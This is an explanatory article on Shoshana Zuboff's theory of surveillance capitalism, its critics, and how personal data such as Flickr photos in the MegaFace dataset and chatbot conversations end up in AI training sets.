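# Surveillance capitalism and AI training data

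## What surveillance capitalism means and how personal data reaches AI training sets

Surveillance capitalism is an economy in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and make money from the predictions. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and emerita professor at Harvard Business School, popularized the term, using online advertising as her main example. AI companies have since trained models on photographs, posts and conversations, many of them about identifiable people, and whether Zuboff's term fits this practice is disputed.

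In 2005 Dominique Allman Papa, of Evanston, Illinois, joined the photo-sharing site Flickr and posted pictures of her two children. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* (Hill and Krolik, 2019), a New York Times article, traces what happened to those pictures. In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a research collection of 100 million photos and videos from the site, including the Papas'. The next year two computer science professors at the University of Washington and their graduate students used that collection to make MegaFace, a dataset for training and testing face recognition. More than 100 organisations entered the university's MegaFace contest, including Google, Tencent and the Chinese face recognition company SenseTime. One of the children, by then 19 and at college, said, "I wish they would have asked me first."

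The case raises the questions of whether the person in the picture was exploited, meaning that somebody took unfair advantage of them, and who is responsible. Responsibility is hard to assign because so many people and organizations handled the photograph. The mother posted it, and Yahoo bundled it with millions of others. David Ayman Shamma, who helped build the collection, said the aim was to give outside researchers the kind of data that Facebook and Google already had. His team released links instead of copies, so that a user who deleted a picture would also remove it from the collection. That safeguard failed once researchers, including the Washington team, downloaded the images and passed the copies on. The university called every use lawful, and SenseTime said it had used MegaFace only for academic purposes. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Springfield, had uploaded photos of his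 wife that ended up in the dataset. He had not yet told her, but he thought that anyone who posts in public should expect copying.

### Where the phrase comes from

The socialist magazine *Monthly Review* titled its July–August 2014 issue "Surveillance Capitalism". In the lead article, which had the same title, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the communication scholar Robert McChesney traced surveillance to the American military, the marketing industry and finance, starting their account in 1945.

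Zuboff was already writing about the subject in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German newspaper. The earliest piece she lists under *Recent Articles* on her website dates from June 2013, and its summary describes the individual as "a mere provider of data". In *Dark Google*, from April 2014, she wrote of "a new commercial logic based on hidden surveillance". The phrase "surveillance capitalism" appears in the summary of her essay of 15 September 2014, about two months after Monthly Review's issue.

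Monthly Review's *May 2016 (Volume 68, Number 1)* (2016) objected that Zuboff wrote of "what I call" surveillance capitalism without mentioning the magazine's earlier article. Its *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* (2018) repeated the complaint after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data, had made the phrase widespread. The magazine has the better claim to the term based on the dates, but the dates don't show that Zuboff borrowed it. Her account of commerce built on hidden surveillance was in print before the magazine's article. Lucas's *The Surveillance Business* traces that account from the 2013 newspaper articles to the 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and most people now use the term in her sense.

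*Big other* (Zuboff, 2015), her first scholarly article on the idea, contains her shortest definition of surveillance capitalism, as a form of capitalism that "aims to predict and modify human behavior as a means to produce revenue" and control over markets. *What Is Surveillance Capitalism?* (Zuboff, 2019) adds where the raw material comes from. Companies help themselves to private experience, keep the records they don't need for improving the service (her "behavioural surplus"), and turn them into predictions to sell to other businesses. She also insists that the arrangement is economic. On her account, algorithms and machine intelligence serve it but are distinct from it, and a democracy could restrict or outlaw the business while keeping the technology. So even by her definition, whether a case counts as surveillance capitalism depends on who profits and from what, not just on whether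 a machine learning system has processed somebody's photograph.

### What training does with an example

A machine learning model is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, or weights, of which a large model has billions. Training data is the collection of examples from which a computer program sets those weights. The program feeds in an example, measures how wrong the model's output is, and works out for each weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error. Then it moves every weight a little in the better direction:

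new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Here the slope is how fast the error grows as that one weight increases. The program repeats this millions of times with different examples.

A face recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and photographs of the same person should land close together. One common training method compares three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of a stranger. Suppose the person's two photographs are 0.9 apart and the stranger's is 0.8 from the first of them. If the designers want the stranger's photograph to be at least 0.2 farther away than the person's second one, the error is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. With enough different people in the data, the model learns to tell apart faces that were not in its training data.

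Earlier face datasets collected from the web relied heavily on celebrity photos, and systems trained on them performed poorly on young people. MegaFace offered photos from Flickr, where ordinary people had posted many pictures of their children.

The people whose faces train a system are usually not the people it identifies. A toddler's face from 2005 may help a camera pick out a protester years later, even if the toddler never comes before such a camera. Hill and Krolik reported that SenseTime's technology had been used to monitor Uighurs in China and that customers of NtechLab, a Russian company, had used its software to identify strangers on the subway. Both companies had worked with MegaFace. But NtechLab said it had never trained the main version of its algorithm on those images, and a company can use a dataset only to test a model trained on other pictures. Nobody has shown that the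 Papas' photographs shaped either product.

Language models, which are behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through the same loop with text. The model sees the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so a probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. If the training text includes someone's online post about a sister's illness, the program adjusts the weights to make the words of that post more probable, exactly as it would for a recipe. Whether anyone can later extract information about the sister from the model is a separate, empirical question.

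### Four routes into a training set

The sister's illness is personal data. European Union law defines the term as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and it calls that person the data subject. Information can be personal data without including a name. MegaFace contained no names, but each picture carried a number that led back to the Flickr account it came from, and Hill and Krolik used those numbers to find many of the photographers. In Europe, a public post about a living person is still personal data, whereas California's privacy statute leaves out much of what people have made public themselves.

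Scraping, in which a program visits web pages and copies what it finds, is the oldest of the four routes to be used on a large scale. In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 321 incidents that journalists had documented up to 2023. One involved Clearview AI, which built a face search tool for American police from photographs it had scraped off the internet. In another, a Californian artist found pictures she believed to be in her private medical record inside LAION, a collection of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because these incidents all reached the press, they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Scraping is still in dispute. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, alleging that it had copied users' posts for training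 without permission. Anthropic contested the claims.

A platform does not need to scrape its users' posts, because they are already on its own servers. In May 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began training its models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the European Union. It offered a form for those who objected, but warned that it might still process information about an objector who appeared in a picture someone else posted.

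Users' conversations are a third source of training data for chatbot companies. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms for Claude's consumer users so that it would train on their chats and keep them for up to five years unless they opted out. People tell chatbots things they would never post, and much of this is about a spouse, patient or boss who has no account and so cannot opt out.

The fourth route is to pay for data, either by licensing it from whoever holds it or by commissioning new recordings. Google and OpenAI signed agreements with Reddit in 2024 for access to the same kind of posts that Reddit later accused Anthropic of taking. The people who wrote the posts were not parties to either deal. Commissioning can be much more respectful. In the 1990s, universities photographed volunteers in studios from many angles for early face recognition research. This produced a constructed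 dataset, which is one that researchers record on purpose with people who have agreed to stated uses. Payment alone doesn't guarantee that people are treated this well. In September 2025, an app called Neon became briefly popular in the United States by paying people to let it record their phone calls, which it sold to AI companies. Neon said that it recorded only its own user's side unless both callers had the app. It went offline within days, after the news site TechCrunch found that users could access one another's recordings.

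A photograph can switch routes on its way to a training set, as the Papas' did. Yahoo supplied it as the platform's owner, and the Washington researchers then copied it in bulk, as a scraper would. The term "data provider" can therefore mislead. It may mean the person a record describes or the person who uploaded it, and in MegaFace these were mostly different people. In the analysis *MegaFace*, Harvey (2021), an artist who tracks face datasets, counted 672,057 identities in photographs from only 48,383 Flickr accounts, or about 14 people for each account. Even if every account holder appeared in the dataset, they would make up only about 7 per cent of the people in it, with the rest there because someone else uploaded their photograph.

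### Copyright, licence and consent

Three separate permissions bear on such a photograph, and arguments about training data often slide from one to another.

Copyright, the right to control copying, ordinarily belongs to whoever took the photo. Appearing in a photo does not by itself give a person any share of the copyright.

Flickr promoted Creative Commons licences, standard permissions that let photographers allow reuse of their work in advance on conditions such as giving credit or making no money from it. Harvey found that 69 per cent of MegaFace's 3,311,471 photographs had licences that ruled out commercial use and that all of them required attribution. The university said it had included the numbers linking pictures to accounts in order to honour the licences. Harvey replies, in effect, that a link is not attribution, and he counts one violation per photograph for every commercial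 use.

That total depends on two questions he can't settle. The first is whether training or testing a model counts as commercial use, which he calls a grey area. The university asked those who downloaded MegaFace to use it only for non-commercial research and education, but many of them were companies, and some later advertised their scores. The second is whether anyone needed the licence. Creative Commons conditions don't apply where copyright law already permits the use, so if a court found the copying to be fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, there would be no violations to count.

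Consent has to come from the person shown in a photograph, so a photographer cannot give it by choosing a licence. A boy in Las Vegas was in MegaFace because his uncle had posted photographs from a family reunion. Nick Alt, a Los Angeles entrepreneur, had chosen Flickr because he could forbid commercial use there, and he was furious to learn where his pictures had gone. Some of them showed children at a public event, who would have had no more say if the researchers had followed his licence exactly.

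In 2019, most American law gave those children no grounds for complaint. Illinois was the exception. Its 2008 statute forbids private companies from collecting a scan of someone's face geometry without consent. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explained that the statute does not cover photographs but should cover face scans. A company could therefore have a license to use an Illinois child's photograph and still break the law by scanning the face without consent. The university responded that the statute did not apply to it because it is a public entity and the statute covers only private ones.

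So the licence can't settle whether the Papas were wronged, and the answer depends on what the companies were doing. Zuboff argues that the companies she describes take people's experience without asking and sell forecasts of their behaviour. Marxist critics such as the editors of Monthly Review object that she has separated surveillance from capitalism as a whole, and others blame monopoly or ordinary profit-seeking. Some writers extend Zuboff's charge to AI and argue that training takes people's lives as raw material, as advertising did. Their opponents think training is different, because a model learns general patterns and its developer need not sell a prediction about anyone in the data. Writers also disagree about who is responsible. One view, close to Scheufele's, is that people should be careful about what they post and use the settings they have. Another is that the duty falls on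 the companies and dataset makers, since they decide what to collect and what to do with it.

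## Zuboff's account of how personal data becomes a product

Zuboff thinks surveillance capitalism began at Google, and she generalises from what Google did with its search records in the early 2000s. In her account, a company first treats private experience, such as a worry about a lump that somebody types into a search box, as raw material it may take for free. It then records the worry as data, uses some of the data to improve its service, and turns the rest into predictions for other businesses.

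Zuboff's moral objection is to the first step, before companies have a database to protect or predictions to sell. In *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice*, a 2019 interview in The Intercept, the reporter asked whether an online ad could ever be good. Zuboff compared the question to negotiating how many hours a day a seven-year-old may work in a factory. For the same reason, she thought it "almost secondary" whether the companies' conclusions about people were right or wrong.

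### Google, 2001 to 2004

A search engine can record the words somebody types, which result they click and how they reword a search that failed. According to Zuboff, Google at first treated these logs as waste and did not store them methodically. Then its staff realized they could use the logs to improve the search engine. If thousands of people type "recieve" and try again with "receive", the search engine can learn the correct spelling. If most people skip the top result and click the third, the ranking is probably wrong. Zuboff, who has no complaint about Google at this stage, calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". People supplied data without meaning to, and Google gave all of its value back to them as better search.

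Google started out by licensing its search engine to other websites, but this brought in little money. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to American regulators, for 2004 shows a loss of $14.7 million for 2000, when the dot-com boom was collapsing. According to Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy*, investors were threatening to pull out. Under that pressure, Google's data scientists found that the traces people left while searching and browsing could predict whether they would click on a particular ad.

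Zuboff calls these traces behavioural surplus. Google used them to compute what she calls prediction products, which estimate what a person or group will probably do and are made to be sold. In her view, the first prediction product to succeed worldwide was the predicted click-through rate, the share of an ad's showings expected to end in a click.

Google reported these results for the period:

| Year | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Changes in how Google sold ads |
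|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $19.1 million | −$14.7 million | First text ads beside search results. AdWords, a self-service programme, opens late in the year and charges for each showing |
| 2001 | $86.4 million | $7.0 million | AdWords still charges for each showing |
| 2002 | $439.5 million | $99.7 million | AdWords charges only for clicks. Google begins placing ads on partners' search pages |
| 2003 | $1,465.9 million | $105.6 million | Google begins placing ads on partners' other web pages |
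| 2004 | $3,189.2 million | $399.1 million | Google ends its older programme, which charged for each showing |

Zuboff points to the 3,590 per cent rise in Google's revenue between 2001 and 2004, which she calls the "surveillance dividend". The percentage is correct, and 99 per cent of the 2004 revenue came from advertising. The yearly totals don't show, however, how much of the rise came from the better predictions that the surplus made possible. Google counted as revenue the full price of ads on its partners' sites, although it passed most of that money on to them. Internet use was also growing quickly, and by 2004 Google was placing ads on thousands of other sites. Better predictions must still have mattered a good deal, because from early 2002 AdWords advertisers paid only when somebody clicked, so an ad that nobody clicked earned Google nothing, however high the bid.

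In *Caveat Usor*, a 2020 book chapter, Zuboff defends the word "surveillance" by comparing the arrangement to a one-way mirror: companies can see their users, but users can't see what the companies are doing. She draws on a memoir by Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, who recalled that co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot" and even had doubts about a screen in the reception lobby that showed live searches. She also cites a patent application that Google filed in 2003, which describes how to infer facts for a user's profile, including facts the user had left out "because of privacy considerations". The application is evidence that Google's engineers had worked out this method, but it doesn't establish that Google used it.

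Google described its business differently to investors in its *Form S-1* (2004), the first filing for its share offering. The founders wrote that serving end users was their "number one priority" and that their ads were "relevant and useful rather than intrusive and annoying". If so, using click records to choose ads also improves the service, and some of what Zuboff counts as surplus belongs in the reinvestment cycle. Zuboff can reply that the ads are for the advertisers, who pay Google for them, and that users are only the subject of that exchange.

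The word "surplus" causes a further difficulty, because using a record does not use it up. Google could use the same click both to correct a search ranking and to price an ad. Whether a record is surplus depends on what a company does with it, so inspecting the logs alone would not show which records are surplus.

### What a prediction is worth

An invented auction makes the value of the surplus easier to see. Two advertisers want the single space beside the results for "shoes". Ad A, for a running shop, bids $1.00 for each click. Ad B, for a discount shoe shop, bids $0.50. In this simplified version the winner pays its full bid whenever somebody clicks, so the search company compares the ads by multiplying two numbers:

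expected income from one showing = bid × probability of a click

Suppose that, on average, 1 per cent of people who search for shoes click on A and 3 per cent click on B. A thousand showings of A would bring 10 clicks and $10, while a thousand of B would bring 30 clicks and $15, so B wins although it bid half as much.

Now suppose the company has kept its users' earlier searches and sees that one of them has been looking up marathon training plans. People with that history click on A 5 per cent of the time, so a thousand showings of A to them bring 50 clicks and $50, and the company shows them A. If runners click on B no more often than anybody else does, the surplus is worth $35 per thousand showings, because the company earns that much more than it would have without the search history.

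A is worth that much only when it is shown to runners, who must be a minority because A's average is only 1 per cent. That average fits if one searcher in five is a runner and nobody else clicks on A. Out of 1,000 showings, the company then gives 200 to A, for 10 clicks and $10, and 800 to B, for 24 clicks and $12. It earns $22 instead of $15, so using everybody's search history has raised its income by nearly half. Most of those people are not runners, but the company had to keep records on all of them to find the ones who are.

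Google's actual auction was more complicated. Google ranked ads by the advertiser's maximum price per click, the click-through rate and some other factors, and it charged each winner only the least that would keep its ad in place. On the invented numbers, B would have to beat the $10 that A offers for a thousand showings, so it would pay just over 33 cents for each of its 30 clicks. Once the company recognises the runners, A has to beat B's $15, so it pays just over 30 cents for each of its 50 clicks. The company's income from a thousand showings to runners rises from about $10 to about $15, a gain of about $5 rather than $35. The running shop pays about $15 for clicks for which it would have paid $50. If a second running shop bid for the same people, the price would rise and more of the value would go to the search company.

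The click-through rates in Google's annual report were also for ads rather than individual users, and the targeting it described relied mostly on search terms, web page content and the user's location. The person-by-person version in the example is closer to what the 2003 patent application described and to what online advertising later became. In real-time bidding, now a common way of selling ad space, companies send out information about a person while a page loads so that advertisers can bid to show that person an ad. Zuboff cites research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, which found that the system exposes the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. The industry's list of nearly 400 categories for describing people and their interests includes "Coffee/Tea", "Pregnancy" and "Panic/Anxiety Disorders".

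Zuboff calls the markets where businesses buy predictions of what people will do "behavioural futures markets", and in later work "human futures markets". In an ordinary futures market, traders agree on a price for something like wheat before it is harvested. The comparison is loose in one respect, because AdWords advertisers paid for clicks and never received a forecast. Google kept its predictions inside the company, where it used them to choose which ad to show and to help set the price. If it overestimated how many clicks an ad would get, Google lost money, not the advertiser. Zuboff's claim that Google sold predictions is therefore strictly true only in the sense that it sold something whose price depended on them.

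### Why users are raw material

In Zuboff's account, users are the source of the raw material, predictions are the product, and advertisers are the customers. She therefore rejects the common saying that if you aren't paying for something online, you are the product. She thinks it, if anything, makes users' position sound better than it is, because companies have no need to bargain with them.

Zuboff uses this account to explain companies' assurance that they do not sell personal data. She told The Intercept that she heard Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, say this in a 2012 speech, and that she called data scientists she knew to ask how he could get away with it. She concluded that he was telling the truth, because Google keeps the raw data, which it needs to make predictions, and sells the predictions. She thinks the same distinction weakens people's right under European law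 to see their data, because a company can hand over what a person typed without disclosing what it then inferred.

Zuboff's picture of companies hoarding data does not fit everything she describes, since real-time bidding sends personal details to many firms. By the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' count, Google alone passes such data to 4,698 companies in the United States. For someone worried about who knows of their pregnancy, that is arguably worse than one company keeping the information to itself.

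Being raw material also leaves people with less power than earlier generations had as workers and customers. Henry Ford needed people who could afford his cars, and Zuboff treats his five-dollar day as a sign of that dependence. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its value peaked at about $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. General Motors workers could strike, and drivers could buy another make of car. Zuboff argues that a company has little reason to give way to the public when it doesn't need them as workers or paying customers.

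That goes too far, because advertisers pay for an audience and an audience can leave. Google told shareholders that its focus on users was the foundation of its success. Zuboff replies that leaving has become unrealistic, now that people need these services for work, school and medical care. This is more convincing for search or a phone's operating system than for a photo-sharing site such as Flickr, whose users had other places to put their pictures.

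### Three pressures

Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies to keep extending the process, whatever their managers would prefer. Advertisers pay more for better predictions, so companies compete on accuracy, which requires collecting data about more and more of people's lives.

The simplest way to improve a prediction is to collect more data. Zuboff quotes Facebook's description of its machine learning system, which took in "trillions of data points every day" and made more than six million predictions a second.

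More of the same kind of data eventually stops helping, however, because a million more searches may reveal very little about whether somebody sleeps badly or is about to move house. Companies therefore look for other kinds of data, from phones, cars and kitchen speakers, and for finer details in the data they already have. Zuboff says that data people hand over freely contains signals they did not intend to give, such as whether they use exclamation marks or how strong the colours are in their photographs. She thinks companies outside the internet industry do this too. In 2018 Jim Hackett, then chief executive of Ford, talked about collecting data from the 100 million people in its vehicles and combining it with the data Ford's lending business already had on its customers' jobs, pay and marriages.

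The last pressure is to change what people do, since the safest prediction is one that the company can make come true. In the auction, if a company raises the runners' click rate on A from 5 to 6 per cent, a thousand showings at full bids bring $60 instead of $50. The company earns the extra $10 whether it finds keener runners or makes the existing ones keener. Zuboff's favourite example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real towns looking for imaginary creatures. Its maker, Niantic, began as a project inside Google. Businesses including McDonald's and Starbucks paid for the game to bring players to their premises, much as online advertisers pay for clicks. Such methods may not steer people as reliably as Zuboff believes, since much of her evidence consists of what companies told their own customers.

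She concludes that data collection must move towards "something like totality". There is some reason to doubt this, because more data about a person earns the company money in the auction only if it changes which ad wins or what the winner pays. If B remains the better choice for somebody after the company has learned their heart rate, the heart rate was worth nothing in that auction, and the company still had to pay to collect and store it. A company can't know in advance which details will matter, so it has a reason to collect widely, but the expense is also a reason to stop somewhere.

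### A fourth commodity fiction

Zuboff uses the work of the economic historian Karl Polanyi to explain how private life could become a raw material for business. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that a market economy depends on three "commodity fictions". Commodities are ordinarily things people make to sell, such as nails or bread, but a market economy also has to buy and sell labour, land and money, so it treats them as if they had been produced for sale. Labour is part of people's lives, and parents do not have children to supply the labour market. Land is nature, and money is a means of exchange. Zuboff adds private experience to the list, as when a walk in the park becomes location data or a conversation in the kitchen becomes a voice recording.

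Polanyi thought the fictions were harmful, because markets in labour and land would wreck people's lives unless laws and institutions restrained those markets. He called the growth of these protections, which included trade unions and collective bargaining, the "double movement". Zuboff argues that experience has become a market material without comparably strong protection. European data protection law is the obvious candidate for that role, but she reads the Irish council's figures as showing that it has reduced the traffic in personal data without ending it.

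The comparison with labour and land fits the taking of experience better than the selling of it. Labour and land are bought and sold, but nobody buys another person's walk in the park, and by Zuboff's own account the company keeps the record of it rather than selling it. The record is closer to an asset, which a company holds because it will bring in income. Only the prediction, or the click that it helps to sell, is a commodity. Zuboff uses both words, writing of "surveillance assets" in one place and of the "commodification of human behavior" in another.

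A worker in Polanyi's history also gets a wage, however poor, and knows that he is working, while someone whose phone records a walk may not know about it. Zuboff therefore also draws on Marx's older idea of "primitive accumulation", the seizures of land and other wealth that gave capitalism its start. She thinks the companies did something similar when they simply declared that people's experience was theirs to use.

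### Unequal knowledge

Zuboff argues that privacy has moved from the many to the few, and that the usual complaint that people have lost their privacy misdescribes the harm. Many people once decided for themselves what to reveal and to whom. Zuboff calls these choices decision rights and claims that the companies that collect personal data now hold them. On her account, Google knows a great deal about other people while keeping much about itself private.

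If privacy just means secrecy, a woman who types a question about a lump into a search engine has given it up and has little to complain about. If it means the right to decide, she decided only to ask the question. The company made all the later decisions, about how long to keep the question, what to infer from it and which businesses could profit from the inference. Zuboff quotes a 1967 opinion by the US Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, who wrote that privacy involves "the choice of the individual to disclose or to reveal".

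She goes on to argue that this choice depends on a more basic right to know about one's own life and to decide who else may know. She calls such rights "epistemic", meaning to do with knowledge, and describes privacy as their effect. When a few companies hold most of them, the result is epistemic inequality, which she defines as "unequal access to learning imposed by hidden mechanisms" for capturing and analysing information. She illustrates this with two texts. The first consists of the posts, photographs and searches that people write and can read. The companies compile the second from the first, and only they can read it. Since the second text is made of inferences, people can't keep out of it by being careful about what they say in the first. Zuboff also rejects the popular phrase "attention economy" because it suggests that people can protect themselves by looking away, although most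 of the collection happens out of their sight.

One objection is that unequal knowledge is not always wrong. Patients are glad that a doctor knows more about a lump than they do, but the doctor's knowledge is supposed to serve them, and they can ask what the doctor knows. Zuboff objects to knowledge that companies gather in secret and use for someone else's benefit, so her argument depends more on the secrecy and the use than on the inequality.

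Zuboff's main example is the case of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notice. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask Google to remove such links. Google's Eric Schmidt described the case as a collision between that right and the public's right to know. Zuboff replies that only one right was at stake, the right to know about a person's past, and that the court gave it to the person instead of to Google.

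This leaves out other people's interests. Costeja González already knew about his foreclosure. The ruling made it harder for others to find out, and some of them, such as a prospective lender, may have had good reason to. Zuboff's case is better when she puts it in terms of decision rights. Before the ruling, a private company decided by itself that an old debt would follow a man for the rest of his life. Afterwards, a court and a public agency had a say. One can accept her point about who should decide and still think the court drew the line in the wrong place.

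### An economic logic

In 2009, after the public learned that Google kept search histories, Schmidt explained that search engines "do retain this information for some time". Zuboff calls this misdirection because she distinguishes the business from the technology. A search engine can return results without keeping anybody's history for years, and companies keep histories because they expect them to be useful or profitable. Her best evidence for the distinction is Google itself, which ran a very good search engine for several years before it found a way to profit from its logs.

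Google could use the same logs and training procedure to make one model that corrects spelling and another that predicts ad clicks. In Zuboff's account, the spelling model belongs to the reinvestment cycle and the click model to surveillance capitalism. An engineer could not tell which was which from the mathematics alone, and would have to ask what the company used each model for and who paid.

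## Critics who see monopoly, rent and ordinary profit-seeking instead

Zuboff's distinction between the spelling model and the click model implies that Google had a fair business until about 2001 and then found an unfair one. Several writers, most of them on the left, accept nearly everything she reports about the second business but doubt that the change was so unusual. They think Google was protecting its markets and looking for more profit, as large companies usually do. Choonara (2019) argues in *The logic of capital online* that the tech giants are "simply outgrowths of capitalist logic", and that anyone who announces a new economic order ends up criticizing the old one too gently.

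The disagreement affects what a government should do. Zuboff thinks a democracy could outlaw the trade in predictions and keep the technology. If her critics are right about the cause, companies that lost that trade would look for other ways to profit from the same records, and training AI models is an obvious one.

### Profits with nowhere to go

Foster and McChesney take their theory from *Monopoly Capital*, a 1966 book by the Marxist economists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy. Baran and Sweezy argued that a few large firms dominate each industry and avoid undercutting one another's prices, so profits grow faster than the firms can find good uses for them. They called this excess the economic surplus, which is unrelated to Zuboff's behavioural surplus. If nobody spends it, factories stand idle and people lose their jobs. American officials feared this in 1944, when war orders had raised output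 by 65 per cent in four years and were about to stop. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, told a congressional committee that the country had no trouble producing things and that "the important thing is markets."

According to Foster and McChesney, military spending and marketing filled the gap, and finance joined them after the crisis of the 1970s. All three created reasons to watch people. In 1946 General Eisenhower, as army chief of staff, asked the army to work closely with civilian scientists and industry, and in 1952 President Truman created the National Security Agency to monitor suspected subversives. Companies that no longer competed on price fought over market share for their brands, so they studied their customers and aimed campaigns at them. Lucas gives TRW as an example of a company where these interests met. In the 1970s TRW, whose businesses included aerospace,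 collected data on tens of millions of American consumers to sell to lenders and had close ties to the CIA.

Google looks like a latecomer in this history. Monthly Review's editors complain that Zuboff separates surveillance from class and the rest of the economy, and says little about the partnership between private companies and the military.

The theory explains well why other companies had so much money to spend on Google's ads, which Zuboff takes for granted. It explains less well why anybody needed records of individuals, since companies can use up their profits just as well on television advertisements without knowing who is watching. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Foster and McChesney report that American advertising spending rose from $3 billion in 1929 to $10 billion in 1957, but GDP rose from about $105 billion to about $474 billion over the same years, so advertising's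 share of the economy fell from nearly 3 per cent to about 2. They do say that advertising is only a small part of marketing, which is very hard to measure as a whole, so the theory may still be right.

Zuboff (2019) deliberately leaves out class, arguing in the journal New Labor Forum that industrial capital fought labour in the twentieth century, whereas surveillance capital now confronts whole societies. The people in MegaFace, who had no employer or trade in common, support her view. But the people whose records a company takes and the people it harms may be different groups. Amy Kapczynski, a professor at Yale Law School, objects in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff's "we" hides who suffers most. She is less worried about suburban teenagers on Instagram than about disabled people whom an automated system cuts off from support, or defendants whom a flawed algorithm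 keeps in jail before trial.

### What advertisers can pay for

Advertising is a cost to the companies that buy it from Google and Facebook, and they pay for it out of what they earn elsewhere. Rob Lucas, in his New Left Review essay on Zuboff's book, thinks this limits the whole business. Google and Facebook can become very rich this way, but he doubts that firms dependent on other firms' revenue can drive capitalism as a whole, as Zuboff says these two do.

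Lucas also doubts that companies want perfect predictions. Suppose a runner is going to buy one pair of shoes this month, and either of two shops would make $40 on the sale. If a search company could guarantee that the runner bought from one shop, that shop would pay at most $40 and the other would pay nothing. If the company could offer each shop only an even chance, each would pay at most $20, and the total would still be $40. The search company gains by finding out who the runners are, but it gains nothing by knowing which shop they will choose. It could push the runner to buy a second pair, but the money would have to come from something else, such as a restaurant meal, and the restaurant would then have less to spend on ads. Lucas concludes that predictions need to be only accurate enough to keep several advertisers competing for the same customers.

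This is a strong objection to Zuboff's claim that data collection must move towards totality, but it assumes that people have a fixed amount to spend. They can also borrow or save less, and Foster and McChesney think postwar marketing got them to do so. Zuboff argues that the methods have spread from Silicon Valley to every part of the economy, so a limit on advertising would not limit surveillance capitalism. Lucas answers that even in "smart" homes and cities, advertising remains the usual reason for private companies to hoard data. That was a fair description when he wrote it, but it is less so now that companies such as Anthropic train on their users' chats and charge for the resulting model.

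Kapczynski suggests that companies have another motive for collecting data, which is to charge each customer as much as they will bear. If an audiobook costs $10 and the seller learns that one listener would have paid $14, charging that listener $14 brings in $4 more without changing what they buy. She thinks this explains much of companies' demand for data, and she is sceptical of the evidence for behaviour modification. In the best-known study of psychologically targeted ads, it took about 7,700 people to produce one extra purchase. She adds that such studies are few and that the methods will probably improve, so it would be foolish to dismiss Zuboff's fear.

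Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, makes the broadest objection. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a review of Zuboff's book in The Baffler, he praises her for documenting how advertising gives companies a reason to take ever more data. But he says she doesn't explain how value is produced in the whole digital economy, only in the part that relies on behavioural surplus. Without that explanation, he argues, nobody can check her assumption that surveillance capitalism is the worst kind of information capitalism. Google's early financial accounts present a similar problem, because they don't show how much Google earned from better predictions.

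Morozov suspects that Zuboff is comparing Google with an idealised Apple. As late as 2009 she praised Apple, Amazon and eBay for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. He asks whether an expensive Apple health service that kept patients' data safe would be better than a free Google one that leaked it, and why those should be the only choices. If companies may push people around with prices but not with data, he says, her complaint is about "surveillance dataism", not capitalism.

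Kapczynski finds the same blind spot in Zuboff's story about Jim Ford, who went to repossess an elderly couple's car, learned that they were choosing between medicine and car payments, and paid the debt himself. Zuboff contrasts him with software that can switch off a car remotely. Kapczynski is astonished that Zuboff seems content with an economy in which the couple had to depend on a kind repo man.

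Zuboff does not seem to have answered Lucas on the limits of advertising or Morozov on value. She needs something like a full theory of value to claim that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, but not to make her moral claim, since taking somebody's search history without asking could be wrong whatever share of Google's revenue it earned.

### Monopoly and the laws behind it

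Zuboff says several times that surveillance capitalism depends on "lawlessness", as if Google had moved into territory that no law yet covered. Kapczynski replies that these companies depend on law every day. Although nobody formally owns data, a company's terms of service give it permission to collect records, and trade secrecy law helps it keep them from competitors and the public. American law also shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Kapczynski adopts the legal scholar Julie Cohen's idea that rules like these add up to a de facto property right in data and algorithms.

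Companies also try to protect these advantages from future legislatures. They argue that trade secrets and data are property, so a government that forces them to disclose either may have to pay compensation, as it would for seizing land. They also argue that trading in data is a form of speech protected by the American constitution, and they support trade agreements that limit what national governments can regulate.

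Kapczynski also criticises the movement for open access and free culture, to which she belonged. In the 1990s and 2000s it argued for sharing and unregulated networks, and against property rights in data. Volunteers wrote open-source code that now helps run Google's Android phones. MegaFace, which she does not discuss, is a similar case. Flickr's photographers chose Creative Commons licences, a product of the same movement, to share pictures with one another, and this made the pictures easy for researchers and companies to gather.

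Zuboff has since moved some way towards Kapczynski. In 2022 she described surveillance capitalism as what happened when American democracy "stood down", which puts the blame on public decisions. But she still describes a failure to act, which legislators could fix by passing a privacy law. Kapczynski argues that legislators also gave companies legal protections. If so, they would have to remove some of those protections as well, or companies would use them against the privacy law.

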